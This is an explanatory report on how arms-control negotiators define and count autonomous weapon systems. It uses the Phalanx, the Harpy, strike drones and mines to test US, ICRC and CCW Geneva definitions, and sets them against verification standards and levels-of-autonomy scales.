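# Defining and counting autonomous weapons for verifiable arms control

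## What a limit on autonomous weapons needs from a definition

The term "autonomous weapon system" most commonly means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but they still disagree about what the term covers. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, reported that international discussions have no single, universally accepted definition. The disagreement matters for arms control, in which states agree to limit what weapons they hold or how they use them, because a government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given up the same thing.

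A weapon system is a weapon together with the sensors, computers, carrier and controls that people need to use it. A missile battery, for example, consists of missiles, a launcher, a radar and a computer that aims the missiles. It does not obviously include a military weather station that sends it data, since the battery can fire without that data. The weather station example comes from *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a blog post in which the international lawyer Aurel Sari asks where a weapon system ends once many machines share information.

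Autonomy describes how a machine does a particular task, so a weapon can be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. A cruise missile, for example, steers itself for hundreds of kilometres towards a target that an officer chose before launch. Arguments about autonomous weapons concern what diplomats call the critical functions, which are identifying, selecting and engaging (attacking) a target. Remote control is a different property from autonomy. A remotely operated drone has no one aboard, but a pilot on the ground chooses what it hits and commands each attack over a communication link. Artificial intelligence does not by itself make a weapon autonomous either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a human-operated camera system whose software points out notable objects but cannot act on them.

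### Four weapons that test a definition

Four kinds of weapon already in service show how hard these terms are to apply, because people and the device divide the work differently in each.

The Phalanx is a gun that the US Navy and other navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres to the ship in about seven seconds, which leaves a sailor little time to spot it, judge it and aim. The crew can therefore switch the gun to automatic mode. Its radar then searches for objects, its computer works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and the gun opens fire, corrects its aim and stops without an order. People decide when to use this mode and can halt the firing. In manual mode the gun still finds and tracks the missile, but a person has to fire. PAX's *Increasing Complexity*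 (2023), a report from a Dutch peace organisation, explains that older defensive systems like this have caused less alarm than newer ones because the user is on the spot and can switch the system off, and because the system reacts only to simple targets such as projectiles in the sky.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and dives on a target. It attacks air-defence radars. Its crew chooses the area, the launch time and the kinds of radar signal that count as hostile. The Harpy then flies there, circles while it searches for such a signal, homes in on the source and explodes. Nobody has to know beforehand that a radar is there, and nobody confirms the target before the dive. Unlike a Phalanx crew, which is on the same ship as its gun, a Harpy crew may be far away and may have made its last decision hours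 earlier.

The pilot of a small strike drone, of the kind that Russian and Ukrainian forces fly in large numbers, finds a vehicle on a video feed and steers the drone into it by remote control. Jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres, so some makers offer terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has marked, even if the link is lost. With the software off, the pilot steers the drone all the way to the target. A more capable program on the same computer could let the drone look for vehicles by itself, with no change to its airframe, camera or warhead.

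An anti-personnel mine needs no computer. A soldier decides where to lay it and when to arm it, and a pressure fuze detonates it when someone steps on it, perhaps years later. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts mines among defensive autonomous weapons because they function independently, through a trigger. Treaty drafters might well prefer to leave them out, since the Ottawa Convention of 1997 already bans anti-personnel mines for its parties. They would then need a definition that excludes mines but still covers the Harpy, which also acts on a trigger.

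### One term, four jobs

Suppose states agreed that no party may hold more than 1,000 autonomous weapon systems. Their definition of "autonomous weapon system" would have to set the treaty's scope, specify what the rule limits, provide a unit for counting, and identify something an inspector can observe. Wording that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A treaty's scope determines which weapons it covers, and it can be wide without prohibiting much. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defends the broad description of autonomous weapons in the Geneva draft and then proposes two narrower rules within it. One would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the remaining weapons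 to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Under those rules a state could still send a Harpy against a military radar but could not lay an anti-personnel mine, if the mine falls within the broad description.

The rule may forbid states to make, hold or transfer a weapon, or to use it in certain ways, and the choice determines what inspectors can check. They can look for forbidden stocks in peacetime, but they can find evidence of a forbidden use only after an attack, in the wreckage and the attacker's own records.

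Counting needs a unit, which neither scope nor rule supplies. For the Phalanx the natural unit is the gun mount, though a treaty could also count the ship that carries it. For the Harpy it could be each munition or the vehicle that launches several. Whether the strike drone counts as autonomous depends on a file, which a state can copy at no cost. Networked weapons are even harder to count. Sari describes a web of sensors, analytical engines and weapons in which one machine spots a target, another validates it and another strikes, with roles that shift with circumstances. Sari argues that, under the wording the Geneva experts adopted, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination of machines makes up the autonomous weapon system. A cap on the number of such systems would then lack a stable unit.

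An observable is a feature or event that an outsider can detect, such as a weight, a gun calibre or a launch. A photograph of a warship shows the Phalanx but not which mode its crew will use. Two strike drones on a bench, one with terminal guidance and one without, can look identical. The mine is the easiest of the four to check, because its fuze alone determines what sets it off and an inspector can take the fuze apart.

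According to the United Nations transcript of the experts' meeting in Geneva on 4 September 2026, the chair put on record that the experts' description depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose of its design. This is sensible for scope, because it stops a state from exempting a weapon by declaring a harmless purpose for it, but it gives an inspector little help. A modern drone's capability depends largely on software, and the description alone does not settle whether a drone that lacks only an update is already capable.

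### How much checking is enough

Checking a limit involves two activities that people treat as one in everyday speech. Monitoring means collecting information about what a state holds or does, and verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping the agreement. For example, taking satellite pictures that show 40 launchers at a base is monitoring. Concluding that those 40 launchers break a limit of 36 is verification, and it depends on the treaty's counting rule as much as on the pictures.

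No verification system catches every violation, so governments need to decide how much detection is good enough. Paul Nitze, a US arms control negotiator, gave the best-known answer in 1988, while the US Senate was considering a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. He considered verification effective if one side would detect a militarily significant breach by the other in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. This standard tolerates minor violations, and the checks it requires depend on how large a breach would have to be to matter in a war and how long the other side would need to respond.

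Software makes that demand much harder to meet. Suppose a state has 100,000 remotely operated drones and has accepted a cap of 1,000 autonomous weapons. If it breaks the cap by building a new type of munition, its rivals have months to notice the factory, the deliveries and the exercises. If it breaks the cap by loading new software onto drones it already owns, its autonomous force could grow a hundredfold in days, and satellite images would show nothing new. Its rivals would still need months to buy interceptors or jammers. Such a cap passes Nitze's test only if outsiders can detect the preparations for the update, or if the treaty counts every drone that could take the update as autonomous from the start.

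Nitze's standard is also less suited to limits with humanitarian aims, because it concerns the military balance between states. Much of the case against autonomous weapons is humanitarian. An unlawful attack on a bus full of civilians is a grave breach even if it doesn't change the military balance. A treaty meant to prevent such attacks needs a way to establish what happened in a single strike, which Nitze's standard does not require.

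### What the Geneva text covers

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the treaty since 2017. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate the elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report characterizes LAWS by their capability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

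Only paragraph 34 of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, extended the limits from use to possession. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that no one could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. A state could keep such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary, and had to destroy them afterwards. In August the ICRC listed the draft's prohibitions, paragraphs 31 to 34, among the elements that states had to retain. On 3 September, in the final week of talks, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed paragraph 34.

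The United Nations transcript of that day, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), gives the reason. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is the language of treaties. In den Bosch thought that "should" risked watering down obligations that states already had, and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria regretted the loss of a paragraph that "contained manufacturing and other issues". Brazil regretted it too but expected later work to solve the problem. Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the diversion of weapons to others.

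A week later in den Bosch presented the adopted elements to the committee preparing the next conference of the treaty's parties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch listed the characterization, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. The list did not include manufacture, stockpiles or transfer. On this evidence the elements govern how states use LAWS and how carefully they review and test them, but do not limit how many they may hold. Even the deleted paragraph would have been awkward to enforce. It applied to weapons that no one could use lawfully, which is a legal judgement that an inspector cannot make by examining a weapon, and it allowed a "minimum quantity" without defining the unit to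 be counted.

The December 2025 draft also lacked provisions for verification, such as declarations of holdings, inspections or a body to carry them out. The closest it came was a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon is lawful, and this exchange was subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, so each state would investigate itself. The summary of the final elements by In den Bosch did not mention verification either. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Someone trying to establish what a drone's software can do would ask for these.

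### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which supported a treaty, wanted twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

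The conference adopted neither plan. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The experts' group will draft it, and only then will the parties decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains. According to UNODA, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward, given that the consensus rule had put a treaty mandate out of reach.

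The states that resisted a mandate differ in their reasons. The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full, sees no convincing argument for extra restrictions and would let each state choose its own forms of human control. It also expects LAWS to reduce the harm that war does, a claim that would be easier to assess if Russia accepted some outside check on the weapons' performance. Turkey said in September that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. China was more guarded in public, supporting further rules under the CCW and asking for a mandate that all sides could accept.

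On the other side, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, according to Jurist. Austria fears that without common rules each state will settle on its own interpretation. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons, once they exist, to spread to police forces and armed groups.

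A binding protocol would not necessarily include verification. The CCW is binding but has no inspectors, while European and North American states inspect one another's forces under the Vienna Document, which is only a political commitment.

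## Definitions by the functions a machine performs

Any binding protocol or political commitment will require states to agree on which weapons it covers. Most governments and organisations that have written a definition call a weapon autonomous if it can perform certain tasks, usually choosing a target and attacking it, without a person's help. These definitions do not depend on the technology inside the weapon, so the Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, long before modern machine learning, meets most of them as easily as a new drone would. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that most definitions treat selecting and engaging targets without human intervention as the key feature.

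Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared the definitions used by states and by bodies such as NATO and the Red Cross in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They identified four aspects that a definition needs to address: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. They concluded that official definitions focus on different aspects, which makes it harder for states to agree on rules. Definitions by function mostly cover autonomy and human control, and leave out adaptation and purpose.

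### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Sari still cited the 2023 version for the department's definition in August 2026. That version defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Removing "human" did not allow machines to count as operators because, as Sari points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

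The words "once activated" and "further" mean that anything people do before they switch the weapon on, such as choosing the area or loading a list of hostile radar signals, does not count as intervention. Actions they could take afterwards count only if the weapon needs them. The directive therefore includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A Phalanx crew, for example, can stop the gun at any moment, but it will fire without any action from them.

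The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which covers most guided missiles. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A pilot who locks a missile onto an enemy aircraft and then turns away has selected the target, and the missile only has to reach it. The word "intended" matters because a homing missile can hit the wrong ship if that ship is in front of its seeker. The missile is still semi-autonomous under the directive as long as its operators follow procedures that make such a mistake unlikely.

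The directive does not cover mines. It generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised guns that defend crewed ships and bases from this review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, notes that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

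The count depends heavily on the definition. The same primer describes these weapons as not yet in widespread development, and as using sensors and algorithms to "independently identify a target" and destroy it without manual human control. An official relying on that passage would expect a count close to zero, whereas the directive's definition would include at least every Phalanx mount in the fleet.

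The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition with fewer qualifications. It defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In 2016 it explained that selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, so "select" covered every step before the attack. The definition has no semi-autonomous category and no exemption for mines. The ICRC nevertheless supported the longer wording under discussion in Geneva, and in August 2026 it called the draft "a workable and principled definition" and urged states not to reduce its scope.

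### How the Geneva wording took shape

The Geneva experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their chair revised after each round of comments. The verbs in its definition changed more than once. The May 2025 version covered weapons that select and engage targets, and for a while the group understood selection to include identification. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated further thoughts on the critical functions in September 2025, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In December 2025 "identify" returned as a separate verb, and it remained in the June 2026 text.

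On 7 July the text became part of a draft final report, with the characterization as paragraph 25. UNODA's list of documents also includes the chair's new proposals on that paragraph, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report of 3 September. The group adopted the report the next evening. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons. In den Bosch more modestly called paragraph 25 a "working characterization".

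The December draft described "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", so the weapon and its electronics had to form an integrated whole. The June draft applied the adjective only to the electronics, referring to "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target". Some delegations found "functionally integrated" unclear in both drafts, and Israel objected that it was ambiguous and potentially very broad. The chair then proposed components that "operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, Germany, Norway, Denmark, Belgium and South Africa supported this wording in the debate of 1 September. South Africa liked it because it could also cover a weapon that works as part of a larger set of systems.

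"Operate together" is easier to understand, but it doesn't make networked weapons easier to count. Two drones from different makers that share a target by radio are operating together, although nobody built them as a single system. Neither phrase lists the parts of a system, so an inspector cannot tell how many systems are in a hangar.

Delegations also disagreed about the wording that links a system's components to its functions. Israel preferred components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, since this would link them more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. The United Kingdom wanted to keep "can", and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium agreed. Ireland had already objected to "designed to" as a loophole that would narrow the scope. Paragraph 25 went to adoption with the words "is capable of". A few hours earlier, In den Bosch had said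 for the record that these words apply to everything that follows them, "including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

This choice means the Phalanx counts under the Geneva wording even in manual mode. The gun does not select targets by itself while a sailor is firing it, but it can when the crew turns a switch.

### Lethal force and human intervention

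The word "lethal" comes from the group's mandate, and delegations disagreed for years about what it adds. In September 2025 the chair tried to define it as "the capacity to cause death to a person", while noting that a system used only to damage objects or cause injury would still count. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records opponents' reply that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The December draft dropped the definition but kept the statement about non-lethal use, which later became paragraph 25(b).

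The argument over lethality returned in the final week, when South Korea, Israel and Greece wanted to add "with lethal force" after the three verbs. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons, and recalled that accepting "lethal" anywhere in the characterization had already been a major concession. Panama said that the term had no legal basis in humanitarian law. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise, which Canada supported and Norway could accept. On 4 September, In den Bosch recorded the understanding that the opening sentence and paragraph 25(b) form a single package, so that any system with the capability counts when someone uses it.

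The effect of the word "lethal" on a definition depends on how states read it. If it means only weapons intended to kill people, the definition excludes the Phalanx, which fires at missiles, and the Harpy, which dives on radars, although these are the two test weapons that most clearly select their own targets. If it means every weapon capable of killing, the definition excludes almost nothing that carries a warhead. Under either reading, the word gives an inspector nothing useful to look for.

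The phrase about human intervention also changed, from "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" in December to "without intervention by a human operating the system" in June. The June wording concerns only the crew. An analyst at a distant headquarters who picks out a particular bunker is not operating the bomb that hits it, so on a literal reading the bomb might seem to have found its target without human intervention. Another clause addresses this by excluding systems when the target has been determined by "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", a group that includes the analyst.

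Neither draft included the directive's phrase "once activated" or specified whether the power to stop a weapon counts as intervention. The capability wording settles the case of the Phalanx, which can complete an attack without anyone touching the controls. It is less clear for a weapon that warns its operator and then waits ten seconds for a veto, because the answer depends on how one describes the human's part in the attack.

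### "And", "or" and the third verb

If a definition treats "identify", "select" and "engage" as three separate tasks and joins them with "and", a weapon must perform all three to count as autonomous. A state could then exclude a weapon by giving a person a token part in one task. For example, an operator might press a key to confirm that the shapes on a screen are vehicles, while the machine picks which of them to destroy.

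In the U.S. Congress, Senate bill S.4697 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can identify, select, or engage targets without further intervention". Because of the "or", a weapon that performs any one of these tasks qualifies. Read literally, the definition covers a strike drone with terminal guidance, because the drone completes the attack alone after the pilot has marked the target. It would also cover an armed, remotely operated drone whose software only recognises vehicles on the pilot's screen, as well as most homing missiles. A cap based on this wording would limit much of a modern army's precision weaponry.

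Sari argues that neither word solves the problem, because the verbs describe tasks that people and machines share. Military staffs narrow down possible targets in stages, and machines take over some of those stages. Before an attack, people decide which kinds of object the weapon may strike, build the profile it will look for and set how close a match has to be. The weapon then searches an area, compares what its sensors detect with the profile and picks out a particular object. Identification and selection thus both begin with people and end with the machine. In den Bosch's own background paper of 2025 separated identification before activation from identification afterwards.

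Sari then tests the mixed cases in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument published on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at West Point, the US military academy. In one, a machine identifies and engages targets but people make all the selection decisions, so the weapon only carries out their choice. In the other, people do all the identifying, down to the specific object the weapon will hit, and the machine selects and engages, so people have again chosen the target. In both cases, whether the weapon is autonomous depends only on who chose the particular object.

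Sari therefore recommends removing "identify" and returning to the approach of May 2025, which counts a system if it selects and engages targets and treats identification as part of selection. This would also cover systems that include a token human, because an operator who confirms that shapes are vehicles has not chosen which vehicle to hit, so the machine still selects the target.

The law on attacks supports distinguishing weapons that find their own targets from weapons sent against a target that a person has already checked. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one classified. An officer can decide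 weeks ahead that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that decision does not show that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Only someone or something that examines the detected object can confirm that, so a weapon that finds its own targets has to do it itself.

The Red Cross and Sari disagree about the user's legal duties, though both regard a weapon as autonomous when it selects the object to attack without a person. The Red Cross holds that people cannot delegate judgements about lawfulness to machines, and it treats each strike as part of an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon. On this view, users must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no object to classify at that moment, so if people had to make every legal judgement before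 activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The Red Cross does not go that far, since it proposes to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

Many states still wanted to keep all three verbs. Nigeria told the group on 31 August that the reference to identifying, selecting and engaging captured the critical functions of these weapons and made the paragraph clear and technologically neutral, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland, South Korea and Spain mainly wanted to avoid reopening a compromise that had taken three years to reach. Ireland called the search for a watertight characterization before negotiations "futile", and South Korea noted that the group had less than 30 hours of meetings left.

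A better reason to keep "identify" than the fear of delay is that mistakes such as the one involving the ice-cream van happen when a machine works out what an object is, and later paragraphs of the text put duties on that step. The draft required the identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the Red Cross wanted to keep that requirement. Naming identification in paragraph 25 gives that requirement something to refer to. It may also help drafters who want to leave out mines, since a pressure fuze reacts to weight and does not identify anything in the ordinary sense. Sari's version would need a separate exemption for mines.

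Sari has the stronger argument for weapons that match objects against a profile, such as the Harpy. For these weapons, the third verb covers nothing that "select" doesn't, and it adds a condition that a state can exploit. The adopted text keeps the verb, so whether the definition covers these weapons depends mostly on the clause on targets that people determine in advance.

### Targets that people choose in advance

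People who launch a weapon have some idea of what it should hit. A Harpy crew, for example, loads a library of hostile radar signals, and a state could argue that the crew has thereby selected the target. The December draft blocked this argument by keeping a system within the characterization even if a human operator set "the parameters of the target(s)". By June the drafters had refined this inclusion to cover cases in which people determine a set of potential targets or their characteristics, and had added an exclusion for cases in which people determine the specific target or group of targets.

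The phrase "group of targets" was a problem because all the tanks in a province are a group. If an officer could determine that group and send a weapon to search the province, the exclusion would cover most of the weapons the paragraph is about. In August the chair suggested adding "specific" before "group of targets". The Red Cross, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the chair's word order could allow a system to pick individual targets within a broader category, while the alternative would make clear that a person had determined each one. Spain would accept the chair's addition but did not want the word moved.

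Norway used examples to clarify the chair's phrase. In its reading, a single vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out the individual tanks, because they are together in space and time. Three named enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, so a weapon sent after all three would count as autonomous. A vehicle is also not part of a specific group merely because it belongs to the enemy.

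The phrase put forward for adoption was "specific group of targets". In den Bosch stated for the record that it means a grouping that the personnel involved in the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. He distinguished this from a set of potential targets or their characteristics. A system that itself determines which objects within a category or class to identify, select and engage still falls within the characterization.

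This closes the widest loophole, because a weapon that searches for a class such as "all tanks in the province" is autonomous even though a person chose the class. A smaller gap remains when an officer sends a weapon against a group, such as a convoy of twelve vehicles, and lets it decide which one to strike. On the chair's understanding, the weapon falls outside the characterization because the officer determined the group, although the machine chose the vehicle. That choice matters a great deal if an ambulance has joined the convoy since the officer last looked.

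Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland raised this timing problem. Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels, and that the text should still cover such systems. Brazil proposed making the exclusion depend on the circumstances of the engagement as well as on the target. The chair's new draft then also required people to determine "the moment of engagement".

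Israel objected that the essential question was who determines the target, not when the attack takes place. China also opposed the addition, saying that since the First World War armies have had weapons set off by something other than their operators, who cannot know the exact moment in advance. If the exclusion required people to know it, many non-autonomous weapons would come within the definition. Singapore said that a state can never determine the exact circumstances of an attack, because the weather and the enemy can both change, and suggested that users should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account. The understanding recorded on 4 September concerns who determined the group and sets no limit on how old that decision may be.

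### Sorting the four weapons

The table applies the three main definitions to the test weapons. The small strike drone appears three times because its classification depends on its software.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | Geneva text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Phalanx, manual mode | Autonomous if "can" refers to the gun and not the mode | Not autonomous while a person selects and fires | Autonomous, because the gun is capable of it |
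| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Strike drone, remote control only | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Strike drone, terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Excluded, because the pilot determined the target |
| Strike drone, software that finds vehicles | Autonomous | Autonomous when the software is in use | Autonomous |
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous on a literal reading | Disputed |

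Every definition in the table classifies the Harpy the same way. People have decided that active hostile radars are lawful targets, but the munition finds the particular radar.

The definitions differ most over mines. A mine fits the Red Cross wording because the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, so the mine determines the victim without anyone intervening. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" uses the same phrase as the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A government could argue that the Geneva text excludes a mine with a pressure fuze, because the fuze neither identifies nor selects a target. China's remark about passively activated weapons suggests that China would take this view. A mine with sensors that compare the sound of a passing vehicle with stored signatures would be much harder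 to exclude on that ground, since it does much the same thing as a Harpy.

### Where a setting moves the line

A user setting can change a weapon's classification, as with Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. Before a strike, its software learns what a type of target looks like, and in flight the bomb compares its camera's view with what it has learned. The bomb attacks only the object a person has chosen unless users allow it to attack secondary targets, in which case it can attack an object it has found itself. The same bomb can therefore be a guided munition on one mission and an autonomous weapon on the next, with no external change.

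Under a definition based on use, whether a bomb counts would depend on that setting for each mission. A state with 500 such bombs might truthfully report 500 autonomous weapons on Monday and none on Tuesday. The Geneva text avoids this by basing its definition on capability. All 500 bombs count because they can choose a target.

The exclusion in paragraph 25(a) partly brings the problem back, however, because it depends on how people plan a particular attack. Nobody can yet say whether it applies to a bomb in a warehouse, because no attack has been planned. This does little harm to a rule on the use of weapons, since investigators can examine the planners' decisions after each attack. A cap on stocks would need a further rule. States could count every weapon capable of choosing its targets, but many weapons that they mostly use in other ways would then count towards the quota. Or they could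 let each owner declare how it intends to use its weapons, but inspectors could not test the declaration.

Guided missiles raise the same difficulty. A crew may fire an anti-ship missile towards the last known position of an enemy frigate, and the missile turns on its seeker when it arrives. Because the crew had one ship in mind, the missile is semi-autonomous under the American directive, which classifies weapons by their intended use. The Geneva group did not adopt a test of intent. If the missile can search an area and attack the first ship that matches, it is capable of selecting a target, and this launch falls outside the group's text only because of the exclusion for a specific target. Germany reported on 31 August that some delegations feared the exclusion of such "fire-and-forget" weapons would make the characterization too narrow. Armies hold these missiles in large numbers, so whether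 they count could affect a numerical cap more than counting every Harpy would.

The December draft allowed for changes to the characterization and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". At the final session, Turkey stated for the record that it understood paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, citing paragraph 25(c). Governments that want to exempt missile defences, homing missiles or mines could therefore raise the matter again in any further talks.

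## Definitions by degree of autonomy

A definition by function sorts weapons into two groups, those that select and attack targets without a person and those that do not. Engineers more often grade machines on a scale from manual control to full autonomy. Grading could suit arms control, since states could ban weapons in the top grade, cap the number in the grade below and leave the rest unrestricted.

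### Scales from manual to autonomous

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and ranked ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. In 2000 Thomas Sheridan restated the scale with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, in roughly these terms:

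1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
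9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

For weapons, the main step is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5 the weapon attacks only if a person approves, and from level 6 it attacks unless a person stops it. The scale can therefore classify a weapon that warns its operator and waits ten seconds for a veto, a case the functional definitions leave unclear. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the computer reports afterwards, which matters more for operating a weapon than for regulating it by treaty.

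Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single number was not enough to describe how automated a system is. They divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each part its own level of automation.

In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) give an uncrewed system separate scores for the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. They explain why with the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help but which nobody would consider highly autonomous.

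The axis for independence has five reference levels. At the lowest, remote control, a person directly controls all the sensing, planning, deciding and acting. The next three are "human lead", "shared" and "UMS lead" (UMS means unmanned system). At the highest level, the machine does everything. "Shared" means roughly equal effort, for example between 45 and 55 per cent each. Programmes may add their own levels, and Huang and colleagues give sample scales with eight and eleven steps. This flexibility suits a procurement office but would cause problems in a treaty, because two states could both report "shared" weapons and mean different things.

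### The test weapons on the scales

The table applies both scales to the four test weapons. The entries are judgements, and some could move by a level.

| Weapon | Choosing the target (levels 1–10) | Carrying out the attack (levels 1–10) | NIST level of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 | Fully autonomous during the engagement |
| Phalanx, manual mode | 4 | 5 | Human lead or shared |
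| Harpy | 7 to 10, depending on what it reports | 7 to 10 | Outside the framework if it counts as a missile |
| Strike drone, remote control only | 1 | 1 | Remote control |
| Strike drone, terminal guidance | 1 | 7 | Human lead |
| Strike drone, software that finds vehicles | 7 or higher | 7 or higher | UMS lead or fully autonomous |
| Anti-personnel mine | 10, read literally | 10, read literally | Outside the framework, because it has no power source |

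The pilot of the drone with terminal guidance chooses the target without help (level 1), and the software then completes the attack alone (level 7). Averaging the two gives level 4, at which a computer suggests one option and leaves the rest to the person, but this doesn't happen at any point in the drone's flight. A treaty that limited weapons above level 5 would cover this drone if the treaty used the higher score, but not if it used the average.

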